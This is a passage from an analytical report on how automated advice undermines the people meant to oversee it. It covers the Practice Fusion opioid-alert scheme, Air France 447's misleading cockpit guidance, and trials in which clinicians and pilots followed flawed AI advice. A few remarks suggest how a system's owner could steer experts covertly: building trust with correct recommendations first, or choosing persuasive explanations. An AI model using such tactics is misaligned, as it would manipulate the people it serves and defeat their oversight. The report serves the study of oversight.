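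Doctors did not receive the software at random, and Li and Zhou identify them by the system they adopted in 2011, not by whether they saw the alert. Some other change among Practice Fusion's customers could account for part of the gap. The study's checks on regulated drugs that the company did not promote make this less likely. The figures are good evidence that the alert raised prescribing but do not confirm the prosecutors' count.

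This case is much clearer than Tesla's prompt on the four tests of manipulation. The companies' emails document the incentive and the intent, and doctors could not see who was behind the advice. Harm is harder to measure, though Li and Zhou found that areas with more Practice Fusion users later had more Medicare patients in treatment for opioid abuse.

### Why doctors' freedom to refuse did not protect patients

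A doctor could close the alert, pick physical therapy from the menu or prescribe nothing. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the doctor had causal power but lacked epistemic access to the most relevant fact about the advice, which was that a drug maker's marketers had helped design the alert. The doctor could consult the CDC guideline for independent information about opioids, but could not learn this from it.

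Crowell & Moring's *Practice Fusion Settlement Highlights Government’s Increasing Focus on Health Information Technology Certification* notes that the criminal allegations concerned payments between a drug maker and a software vendor. In a more familiar kind of kickback case, the doctor takes the money and knows that someone is trying to buy a prescription, but here an honest doctor would have had no payment to turn down or report.

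The scale of the program also made the doctors' veto less effective. Practice Fusion's sales forecast was 2,777 extra patients, or about one in every 2,700 of the patients involved in the alert's first five months. Doctors could ignore the alert almost every time and Purdue would still make money. A doctor who reviewed a week of their own prescriptions would be unlikely to notice such a small shift.

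If Li and Zhou are right about habits, the veto failed in another way after 2019, because doctors no longer had an alert to refuse but were judging by a standard it had helped to shape. More experienced prescribers of these drugs were less affected, presumably because they had more knowledge of their own to weigh against the advice.

A second human check, inside Purdue, had the same problem. In December 2016 Practice Fusion presented early results at Purdue's headquarters. They showed a general shift from immediate-release to extended-release opioids, and lower pain scores afterwards in only 39% of patients on extended-release opioids, the worst result of any treatment compared. Doctors may give these drugs to the patients who are hardest to treat, so the figure does not prove that the drugs work less well, but a neutral adviser would have investigated it.

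A Purdue lawyer at the meeting had reservations about the program's legal review and considered pausing the program. Practice Fusion then gathered materials for a belated review but left out any explanation of the commercial aim. The lawyer had the standing to object, but the people under review chose the evidence. The alert ran for over two more years.

### The settlement and outside review

The $145 million settlement has three parts:

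- a criminal fine of $25,398,300
- forfeiture of $959,700, the amount Purdue had paid
- a civil payment of $118,642,000, of which about $113.4 million went to the federal government and up to $5.3 million to the states.

The civil payment resolved other claims as well as those about the opioid alert. These were that Practice Fusion had obtained certification for its software under false pretences and had taken kickbacks for thirteen other sponsored alert arrangements. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, drug companies selected guidelines for alerts, set the criteria that triggered them and sometimes drafted the wording. Practice Fusion did not admit liability for any of the thirteen arrangements, so they are evidence of how widely it sold sponsorship, but not proven cases of manipulation.

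Prosecutors agreed to put off the criminal case for three years if the company met their conditions. Practice Fusion had already removed its sponsored alerts and stopped selling new ones. Any future sponsored alert would need approval from an outside oversight organization before doctors saw it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Oversight Organization Mandate Addendum* (2020) required that organization to hire medical experts with no financial connection to the sponsor. The experts had to make sure each alert was medically appropriate and commercially neutral.

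This remedy gives the check to a reviewer who can ask who paid for the alert, compare every threshold with the guideline and look at prescribing across thousands of doctors. A doctor in the middle of an appointment can't do any of this. Disclosure to doctors might also help. Li and Zhou found that the lasting effects were smaller in states where the settlement had attracted more public attention, while state limits on opioid prescribing made no meaningful difference.

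But the reviewer depended on the company for information and fees. After the first oversight organization resigned, prosecutors alleged that Practice Fusion had not given it adequate access to information and witnesses, had not paid some of its expenses, and had failed to replace it. Practice Fusion denied breaking the agreement. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations* (2022), the dispute ended in March 2022 with a $200,000 fine and an eleven-week extension.

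Review before use works well for a rule-based alert because an expert can read all of its rules and menu entries. If drug companies paid for a free assistant built on a language model, its developer would have the same motive to favour their products. But the assistant would write a new answer to each question, so a reviewer would have to test large samples of answers for bias towards those products, as well as examine the contracts.

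## Cockpit guidance: the loss of Air France Flight 447

An expert could have found the bias in the Practice Fusion alert by reading its rules, but rules that look sound can also mislead when their input data are wrong. On June 1, 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Its speed sensors had probably iced over, and two systems meant to guide the pilots may then have encouraged the wrong response.

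The fullest account is the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French authority that investigates air accidents to improve safety, not to assign blame. Its investigators worked from the flight recorders, which search teams raised from the seabed almost two years after the crash.

### The flight director and the stall warning

The flight director shows the pilot which way to steer. On the A330 it normally appears as two green bars in the middle of the main flight display. The vertical bar shows which way to roll, and the horizontal bar shows whether to raise or lower the nose. When the bars form a centred cross, the aircraft is following the path the flight computers have calculated. The autopilot flies the same path when it is on.

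The computers need valid air data from at least two of three separate sources to calculate the bars. If they reject two sources, the bars vanish, but the flight director stays switched on and its button stays lit. Once two sources agree again for about a second, the bars return automatically. The autopilot and the automatic thrust come back only if a pilot presses a button.

When the bars return, the flight director may also be in a different mode, now guiding the pilot to hold a heading and a rate of climb or descent. A line of abbreviations on the display shows the current mode, but a pilot in difficulty can easily miss it.

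The stall warning depends on the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, called the angle of attack. Above a certain angle the wing loses lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. In normal operation the A330's computers keep the angle below that limit even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. When the computers reject the speed data, this protection disappears and the pilot has only a warning, which consists of a voice repeating "stall", a cricket-like sound and a general warning light. Flight 447's cockpit did not display the angle itself.

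### From the autopilot's disconnection to the crash

At about 2:02 Universal Time, the captain left the cockpit to rest. The copilot in the right seat was flying, and a more experienced copilot sat on the left. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, probably because ice crystals had blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed from air pressure.

The flying pilot took the controls and pulled the nose up while trying to correct a roll. The stall warning sounded briefly twice. The speed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60, the automatic thrust disconnected and the bars vanished. The other copilot said they had lost the speeds and began reading out fault messages.

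Within ten seconds the nose had risen to 11 degrees. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. The other copilot noticed the climb and told the flying pilot several times to go down. The flying pilot pushed the nose down enough to slow the climb but not enough to stop it.

At 2:10:51 the stall warning started again and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Neither copilot mentioned it. The flying pilot selected full thrust and continued to pull up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall.

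The captain returned at about 2:11:42. The warning stopped within seconds, although the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. None of the three pilots identified the stall. The recordings end at 2:14:28, with the nose still 16 degrees above the horizon.

The other copilot's request to descend shows that the human check worked briefly. The altitude and nose position still indicated the climb, so he had independent information. But he then went back to the fault messages, probably because he thought the correction was under way.

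### What the bars probably commanded

The flight data recorder stored whether the bars were on the display, but not where they pointed or the speed shown to the flying pilot. The BEA had to recalculate the bars' positions from other data, accurately for some periods but only to within a rough limit for others.

| Bars visible | Goal of the horizontal bar | What was happening |
| --- | --- | --- |
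| 2:10:17 to 2:10:21 | Return to the cruising altitude | The nose was rising |
| 2:10:26 to 2:10:36 | Climb at 6,000 feet a minute | The other copilot was asking for a descent |
| 2:10:42 to 2:10:43 | Climb at 1,400 feet a minute | The climb was slowing |
| 2:10:47 to 2:11:40 | Climb at 1,400 feet a minute | The long stall warning began and the aircraft started to fall |
| 2:12:52 to 2:12:58 | Climb at 1,400 feet a minute | The aircraft was deep in the stall |
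| 2:13:57 to 2:13:58 | Unknown | The aircraft was deep in the stall |

The flight director's target was a climb of 6,000 feet a minute, which nobody in the cockpit had chosen. When the bars returned, the aircraft was already climbing at roughly that rate because of the pilot's error, and the target seems to have been set from that climb. The horizontal bar first directed the pilot to lower the nose, which matched the other copilot's request, and then to raise it.

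The most important period is the 53 seconds from 2:10:47, when the flight director bars reappeared with a slight nose-up order. The long stall warning began four seconds later. As an aircraft loses speed, a pilot can keep climbing for a while by raising the nose further, but this increases the angle of attack. The pilot therefore needed to lower the nose in response to the stall warning, but following the bars meant climbing.

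BEA suggests that the bars could have led the pilot to aim for a nose angle of about 12.5 degrees. The same figure appears in the stall procedure for take-off, which he may have remembered without recalling that it did not apply at high altitude. If so, the bars and his memory would have seemed to confirm each other.

Some evidence suggests that he followed the bars. After the long warning began, the aircraft symbol on his display stayed close to the horizontal bar and, on average, slightly above it. BEA thinks the flight director likely influenced him, but also says that the crew may not have noticed the bars disappear and reappear. The match is weak evidence, because a pilot pulling up for another reason would also have stayed close to a bar that indicated a raised nose.

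The first pull came before the climb targets, so they cannot have caused it. Surprise probably contributed, and a false altitude reading may have too. The A330 uses measured speed to correct its altitude reading, so the blocked probes made the flying pilot's display show a sudden loss of about 330 feet. He may have been trying to regain that height, although the aircraft had not lost it.

The bars probably became more convincing because they vanished and returned. If guidance disappears when the data are bad, a pilot can reasonably assume that the data are good when the guidance returns. Neither copilot called for the unreliable airspeed procedure, which addresses this problem by requiring pilots to switch off the flight director, autopilot and automatic thrust, and to set a known nose angle and thrust.

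The BEA recommended that regulators require recorders to store the position of the flight director bars, and that aircraft carry a camera aimed at the instrument panel. It noted that many similar recommendations over the previous ten years had brought no real progress. With a complete record, investigators would not have to guess what guidance the bars displayed, though they still would not know what the pilot was looking at.

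### Why the stall warning stopped and came back

The sensors that measure the angle of attack need enough airflow to give a reliable reading. Engineers therefore made the computers treat the readings as invalid when all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots. This prevents false alarms, but it had a perverse effect during the stall:

1. The angle of attack rose above 40 degrees, and all three measured speeds fell below 60 knots.
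2. The computers marked the angle readings as invalid.
3. The warning stopped because it had no valid angle to compare with its threshold, although the aircraft was still stalled.
4. When the pilot lowered the nose, the angle decreased and the measured speeds rose, so the readings became valid again.
5. The angle was still far above the threshold, and the warning sounded.
6. When the pilot raised the nose, the measured speeds fell and the warning stopped.

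The alarm started when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action, and stopped when he raised it. People usually expect an alarm to stop when they make things better, so a pilot who judged his inputs by this one would have learned to keep the nose up.

The stall warning came back ten times after 2:11:45, and the flying pilot responded at least twice by pulling up. The first time was at 2:12:52, when the flight director bars also returned because they depended on the same speed data. For about six seconds, the bars directed him to climb while the stall warning gave no instruction. His response is consistent with this feedback having misled him, though the recordings can't show how he interpreted it.

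The feedback did not cause the stall. The warning had sounded for 54 seconds when the 60-knot rule silenced it, and BEA thinks it was probably too late to recover by then. The rule did make it harder for the captain to tell what was wrong. He must have heard the warning as he approached the cockpit, but it stopped just after he came in and then sounded only in bursts.

False speed readings had also affected the first two warnings. The warning threshold rises as the aircraft's speed falls relative to the speed of sound. With all three probes blocked, the threshold jumped to about 10 degrees and cut the warnings short, even though the aircraft was still above the correct threshold. The crew therefore first heard only short fragments of the warning, which were easy to dismiss.

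### Pilot error, training or misleading guidance

Airbus and Air France have blamed the pilots, and the case for this view is serious. The aircraft was still flyable when the autopilot disconnected. A simulation showed that if the pilot had done nothing, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left with little change in altitude. The BEA could explain his first sharp pull on the sidestick as a reaction to surprise, but it found no single explanation for why he kept pulling.

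BEA studied thirteen earlier cases in which Airbus A330s and A340s lost reliable airspeed in cruise, and all of the aircraft stayed within their safe limits. In another case, in 2003, both pilots of an A330 operated by the Brazilian airline TAM pulled up when the autopilot disconnected. They pushed the nose down sharply when the stall warning sounded, and the aircraft's altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

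The same thirteen cases also support the argument that training was at fault, because none of those crews appears to have applied the unreliable-airspeed procedure. In a wider comparison of seventeen events, the stall warning surprised many crews, who tended to think it was inconsistent with the situation. An airline can't reasonably treat a response as a safeguard if its pilots rarely make it.

The copilots of Flight 447 had never practised that procedure or manual flying at high altitude. Their simulator session on unreliable airspeed took place at low altitude, and they knew what was coming. The simulator also showed no fault messages, whereas the real failure produced a confusing series of them. In their stall training, the warning also came when they expected it, at about 10,000 feet, and they had prepared their response.

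The argument about misleading guidance applies to the cockpit messages as well as to the bars and the stall warning. The flight-control computers had detected that the speed readings were unreliable and rejected them, but the crew received no message about this. The messages they did receive listed consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot. One gave a maximum speed without a minimum, which could have led the crew to think that flying too fast was the main danger.

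The flying pilot may have believed the aircraft was flying too fast. An arrow on the display predicts the speed ten seconds ahead, and it wrongly indicated acceleration around the start of the long stall warning. He also felt the aircraft shake, which pilots' training had linked to excessive speed as well as to stalls, although on the A330 it happens only near a stall. These cues may help explain his errors. He later said he had the impression that they "have speed", cut the thrust to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes.

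Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for effective oversight. The crew had causal power, because the controls responded throughout, but they lacked epistemic access. Surprise and a constant altitude alarm probably weakened their self-control. The evidence is strongest that the pilot's inputs caused the stall and that his training had not prepared him for the failure. It is weaker on whether the bars made him pull up, but they clearly did not help him recognise his mistake.

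French courts have disagreed about who was legally responsible. In 2023 a lower court acquitted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter. It found that the companies had made mistakes but that nobody could prove the mistakes had caused the crash, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). Prosecutors had asked the court to drop the charges but appealed the acquittal.

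On May 21, 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies, called them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, and fined each €225,000, the maximum. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. She also said the companies could have prevented the disaster if they had fully grasped how serious the failure was.

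The families' lawyers had argued that the companies knew about the probe problem and that the pilots lacked training for such a high-altitude emergency. Madec's remarks, as AFP reports them, fit that argument but do not mention the flight director, so the conviction is poor evidence of how much the bars influenced the pilot.

Both companies said they would appeal, according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). No further ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

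### A fault, not a deception

Nothing in Flight 447 was meant to deceive the pilots. The flight director and the stall warning followed fixed rules and did not learn from how pilots reacted. Neither system benefited from a climb, so the case fails the incentive and intent tests of manipulation. Design choices that each had a reasonable purpose made a sensor fault worse. The guidance was covert only in that the crew could not see how it worked. The manuals did not explain how the stall warning functioned, and the flight director bars did not show that they were based on doubtful data.

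The Boeing 737 MAX came much closer to deception. Its MCAS system could push the nose down automatically in response to a single angle-of-attack sensor. False readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and told airlines about it only after the first crash, so the first crew did not know it existed. The crew of Flight 447, by contrast, knew they had a flight director and could have switched it off. In a 2021 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the aviation regulator about MCAS. The deception was the work of people, because MCAS also followed fixed rules and did not learn. Unlike the A330's bars, MCAS moved the aircraft itself instead of advising the pilot.

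### Changes to the aircraft and to training

BEA asked the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to review both advisers. Its main recommendations on cockpit design were:

- reconsider whether the bars should return without any action by the crew
- make the bars disappear, or give suitable orders, when the stall warning sounds
- review how the stall warning works at very low measured speeds
- consider a specific message when the computers detect a failure such as unreliable airspeed
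- decide when a stall warning must be visible as well as audible.

It also asked European and US regulators to consider requiring a display of the angle of attack. Pilots could use the display to check the stall warning, but it would need to work in conditions where the A330's computers had rejected the angle-of-attack readings.

BEA expected that requiring pilots to switch the flight director bars back on, as they must with the autopilot, would prompt them to check the mode and the commands. It would also add a task when the crew already had too many. Hiding the bars during a stall warning would remove the contradictory advice without adding a task or requiring the pilot to notice anything.

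The changes that companies and regulators had made by July 2012 mostly concerned the probes and training. Air France began fitting its aircraft with a newer model of probe on May 30, 2009, the day before Flight 447 took off, and finished replacing the old model by June 11. EASA later banned the old model from A330s and A340s and allowed the newer one in only one of the three positions.

Air France also added simulator sessions on unreliable airspeed, high-altitude flying without the usual protections, and the approach to a stall. In December 2010, EASA told crews not to reconnect the autopilot after such a failure until the speeds had been consistent for 30 seconds. BEA's list of completed changes includes no change to the automatic return of the bars or to the 60-knot rule.

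## Experiments with doctors and pilots who had the final say

Researchers can test how advice affects experts' decisions by giving the same case to comparable experts with good advice, bad advice or no advice, and comparing what they decide. But nobody can rerun Flight 447 without the flight director to see whether the pilot would still have pulled up.

If experts rejected all wrong advice, those who received it would do no worse than experts working alone. Studies that include unaided decisions can test this directly. Other studies compare wrong advice only with right advice, which makes the harm from wrong advice look larger because right advice raises the scores used for comparison.

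### Physicians with a flawed language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult ordinary medical references as well as suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half of the physicians got the model's suggestions unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the suggestions for three of the six patients.

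Participants did not have to consult ChatGPT, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Three other physicians then scored the participants' reasoning without knowing which advice each had received. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the leading diagnosis alone, the adjusted gap was 18.3 points.

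These averages probably understate the effect of a bad suggestion, because both groups got sound advice on three of the six cases. If the groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the cases with flawed advice was about 28 points.

The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. It also had no untrained group. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) concludes that training did not prevent the effect but may have reduced it.

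Doctors don't simply follow language models' advice, though. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 for a set of difficult cases. The physicians with access had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, while the model alone scored 92%. Either the physicians did not get the model's best answers or they did not act on them, and the trial did not measure which. An expert with a veto can also make the result worse by rejecting correct advice.

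### Wrong suggestions and missed cancers in mammograms

In an earlier experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each image and believed it came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the system credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

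Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* with 20 radiology residents, who are doctors still in specialist training. The residents read written descriptions of 15 invented cases rather than images. Each case came with an AI estimate of the cancer risk, which either fitted the case or indicated the wrong level of risk, differing from the fitting estimate by 33 to 80 percentage points.

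| Readers | Task | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | Rate the image | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | Rate the image | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | Rate the image | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Residents in years 1 to 3 (Dusunceli Atman and colleagues) | Choose the next step for the patient | 77.3% | 45.3% |
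| Residents in years 4 and 5 | Choose the next step for the patient | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Experience helped in both studies, but by very different amounts. It seems odd that fourth- and fifth-year residents resisted wrong advice almost completely while very experienced radiologists did not.

The difference between the tasks probably explains much of this. A written description already lists the findings, so a resident who knows what they mean can see that the risk figure conflicts with them. A radiologist looking at an unclear image must decide what the findings are, and the suggestion can influence that decision. The wrong estimates shown to the residents were also far off, which made them easier to spot.

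The residents also rated their confidence in each AI estimate from 1 to 5. The advanced residents gave correct estimates a median rating of 5 and wrong ones a 1. For the early-stage residents, the medians were 4 and 3. The early-stage residents seem to have had some doubts about the wrong estimates, but not enough to disregard those estimates. In cases of cancer, their share of correct decisions fell from 92% to 48%.

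The radiologists' experiment began with ten correct suggestions. The owner of an AI system who wanted a doctor to accept a bad recommendation could build trust in the same way, with a run of good ones.

Neither study had readers work without advice. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) included this comparison in *Automation bias in action*, and used a commercial product instead of invented suggestions. Ten readers from the UK's national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with software that marked suspicious areas and gave each a score. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the software missed and 14 healthy cases that it wrongly flagged.

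On the 14 cancers the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the software, or from about ten cancers to five or six. When the software marks nothing, experts can evidently miss cancers they would detect on their own.

The false alarms had the opposite effect. Readers correctly cleared 21% of those healthy cases unaided and 39% with the software, even though it had marked something in each one. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy case with three marks, scored at 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on it unaided, but only two did with the software. The low scores may have reassured them. Seeing the cases for a second time could also have helped, but that makes it harder to attribute their worse results on missed cancers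 to anything other than the software.

A doctor reading a scan can inspect a mark made by the software and dismiss it, but has no mark to inspect when the software misses a cancer. The medical students in Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment had a similar problem when an alert failed to appear.

Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. On cancers the software had missed, readers fixed their gaze on 0.44 points a second, compared with 0.47 when they read unaided. That change seems too small to account for the whole loss, so readers may have looked at some of the cancers and judged them harmless. The researchers suggest that vendors should set their software to miss as few cancers as possible, because readers can reject false alarms. But readers also took longer when there were more marks, with median reading time rising from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four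 or more.

### Whether explanations expose bad advice

A common proposal is to show experts why the system gave its advice, so that they can reject it when the reasons are poor. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing failure. Each participant saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased.

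Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that one biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Half of the participants also saw a heatmap, which colours the parts of the chest X-ray that most influenced the prediction. For this model, the heatmap highlighted areas of low bone density, which is a sign of old age and not of pneumonia.

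| What the clinician saw | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
| --- | --- |
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

The heatmap recovered only about two points of the loss, a difference that was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the study rules out a full recovery, but the heatmap may still recover a useful part of the loss.

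To benefit from the heatmap, a clinician had to notice the highlighted area, know that it was irrelevant to the diagnosis, conclude that the prediction was unreliable, and then judge the case afresh. Failing at any step would leave the bad advice uncorrected. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it conveys.

More recent evidence is more favourable to explanations. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes a 2026 study led by Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, with AI ratings, and with AI ratings plus heatmaps, with at least a month between readings. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the ratings by one category, making them wrong but plausible.

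When radiologists saw the altered rating before making their own decision, they followed it in 36.1% of cases without heatmaps and 17.8% with them. Heatmaps helped the least experienced radiologists most, reducing their rate from 41.7% to 20.0%. Even the most experienced still made a biased decision in about one in six altered cases.

Heatmaps may have helped in Milan and not in the American study for several reasons. Breast radiologists interpret images for a living, while the American participants were general hospital staff. The American model also relied on the wrong features, so its heatmap and its prediction had the same flaw. In Milan the researchers altered the ratings, and if the heatmaps still came from the original analysis, a map showing little of concern beside an alarming rating would have revealed the error. A model that was actually faulty might not produce such a mismatch.

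The Milan result is also less reliable than its large effect suggests, because only six people took part and they used the heatmaps in the last of three rounds, after seeing every image twice.

A third result concerns overall accuracy rather than the detection of bad advice. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% unaided to 87.7% with AI predictions, and to 88.5% when a visual explanation was added. The last increase was not statistically significant.

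Explanations of this kind can help experts notice bad advice, but the evidence does not show that they do so reliably. The explanations in all three studies were also honest attempts to show what the model had based its advice on. A system's owner or training process could instead select explanations that make the advice harder to refuse.

### Pilots choosing where to divert

Pilots divert when they can't land at the planned destination, for instance because of a technical failure, a sick passenger or a closed airport. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, studied how software affects their choice of a new airport. They recruited 32 professional pilots from four German airlines, with a median of 2,500 flight hours, and put them one at a time in a simulated Airbus A320.

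A tablet beside the pilot listed nearby airports with their runways, weather, flying time and the fuel that would remain on arrival. Eight pilots used each of four versions. The first recommended up to three airports once an emergency began. The second, which the researchers call continuous support, gave no recommendations but highlighted possible problems in yellow and red throughout the flight. The third combined the first two. The fourth showed the plain table, and only in an emergency. The researchers presented the software as AI, though a hand-tuned formula produced the scores.

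The versions encouraged different ways of thinking. A pilot reasoning backward starts from the recommended airport and looks for reasons to reject it, while one reasoning forward starts by working out what matters in the situation, then finds options and compares them. Many airlines teach a forward method called FOR-DEC, which covers facts, options, and risks and benefits before the decision.

Backward reasoning can miss whatever the software leaves out. The study's third emergency tested this. About an hour before landing in Hamburg, pilots learned that a power cut had closed the airport. The software ranked Hanover first, which is the usual alternative and has good ground connections to Hamburg. But its formula ignored traffic, and many other aircraft bound for Hamburg would also go to Hanover. In the real incident behind the scenario, Hanover had filled up.

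Zhang and colleagues told the pilots that the AI considered only information in the table, and encouraged them to think beyond it. Pilots who brought up traffic themselves learned that Hanover was running out of space. The researchers counted pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic as overreliant.

| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Chose Berlin |
| --- | --- | --- |
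| Plain table | 1 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Berlin was a sound choice, but the software did not recommend it, because the weather there was slightly worse. Seven of the eight pilots with the plain table chose it, and none of those who had only recommendations did.

Overreliance was six times as common with recommendations alone as with the plain table, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.02, one-sided test). The size of the effect is very uncertain because the groups were small, and the confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.92 to 39. The increases for the other two versions were not significant. Three pilots overrelied when given both kinds of support, compared with six given recommendations alone, but chance would produce a gap at least that large in that direction about one time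 in six.

Only two pilots in the recommendations group thought of the traffic. Both had ignored the recommendations and worked out their own options, which fits the argument for forward reasoning. With so few pilots, though, the effect of the method is hard to separate from the habits of those who use it. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023), online volunteers spotted a recommender's errors better when they saw the context first, which offers some support for forward reasoning.

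Continuous support also introduced a bias by highlighting slightly wet runways in red, including Berlin's, although the pilots considered them safe. Pilots who saw the plain table mentioned the wet runway briefly or not at all, but many who saw the highlights found them hard to ignore. One explained, "To me, red is always intuitively, it doesn't look so good," and started to consider Hanover.

In interviews, all the pilots accepted the hints and highlights, while eleven rejected recommendations or found them unhelpful. That preference makes sense if the aim is to leave the decision to the pilot. But hints and highlights may also be harder to veto than recommendations, because a cell highlighted in red can shift a decision without proposing anything the pilot could refuse.

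### Results the pilot study's authors did not expect

After an engine failure near Geneva, all three AI versions saved time over the plain table, by 85 seconds with recommendations, 99 with continuous support and 119 with both. The differences among the three were not significant, although Zhang and colleagues had expected recommendations to produce faster decisions than continuous support, but also more overreliance.

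In the scenario where a passenger had a heart attack over the Atlantic, pilots with both hints and recommendations decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone, though the evidence is weak (p = 0.07). Many had used the hints to prepare a plan during normal flight, so the recommendation only confirmed it. Pilots with recommendations alone had to check an unfamiliar proposal before deciding. In the Hamburg scenario, which had no time pressure, the versions made no difference to decision time.

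Preparation did not always help. Handling the engine failure took several minutes, and the aircraft's movement in that time made earlier plans out of date. Before the Hamburg closure, pilots had mostly prepared for an urgent landing, but the problem they then faced wasn't urgent. After such interruptions, they tended to return to reasoning backward.

The heart attack scenario also failed as a test of the veto. Four pilots in an earlier focus group had said they would prefer an airport in Europe, so the researchers had the software recommend Casablanca to see how pilots would react to advice they disliked. But 31 of the 32 pilots in the experiment chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight with the plain table, and most did so because it was about ten minutes closer. We can therefore infer little about the software's influence from their agreement with it.

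Besides accepting or refusing the recommendations, pilots could edit the criteria behind them, and a few did so until the software favoured the airport they already wanted. They then took the result as confirmation, although they had changed the criteria to get it. One pilot couldn't get the software to favour their preferred airport and reconsidered the decision, which is closer to how a second opinion should work.

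Several pilots suggested that the software should withhold its recommendation until they had decided for themselves. One compared this to a captain who asks for the first officer's view before giving an opinion. However, in some cases in the Milan study, radiologists gave their own reading before they saw the AI's rating, and they still changed a correct reading towards an altered rating 33.9% of the time, almost as often as they followed an altered rating shown first. Deciding first at least leaves a record of the expert's own judgment, which someone can later compare with the final decision.

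### From wrong advice to advice chosen to steer

The studies show that being free to refuse bad advice does not reliably protect experts from it, even when they have the evidence to reject it. The American doctors and the British screening readers did worse with bad advice than they had alone, and the pilots with recommendations did worse than those without. The studies do not show how often this happens at work, because most of the experiments contained far more errors than a deployed system would. In four of the medical studies, between 30% and 50% of the advice was wrong.

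It is not clear which way this distorts the results. Frequent errors should put people on guard, so a rare error in ordinary work might be more likely to go unnoticed. On the other hand, a doctor with a real patient has stronger reasons to check than a volunteer with an invented one, and can order another test or ask a colleague. The pilots in the simulator flew alone, whereas on Flight 447 the second pilot noticed the climb.

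Evidence from real care is more encouraging about AI advice overall. Sánchez reviews a Swedish trial in which nearly 106,000 women had their mammograms read either in the standard way or with AI support. Doctors could overrule the software. The AI-supported readings caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the standard readings, with no loss of specificity. But the trial measured only the overall result, and most of the software's advice was good, so it does not show how often doctors caught its mistakes.

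Long use of AI may also weaken the skill that a veto depends on, an effect that a one-day experiment would miss. Sánchez describes a study of 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres, who look for growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They found such growths in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI in the three months afterwards. Other changes over those months could explain the fall, and a single study can't show that the loss lasts.

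In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much whether they believed it came from an AI or from a human expert. Telling doctors to distrust computers would therefore address only part of the problem.

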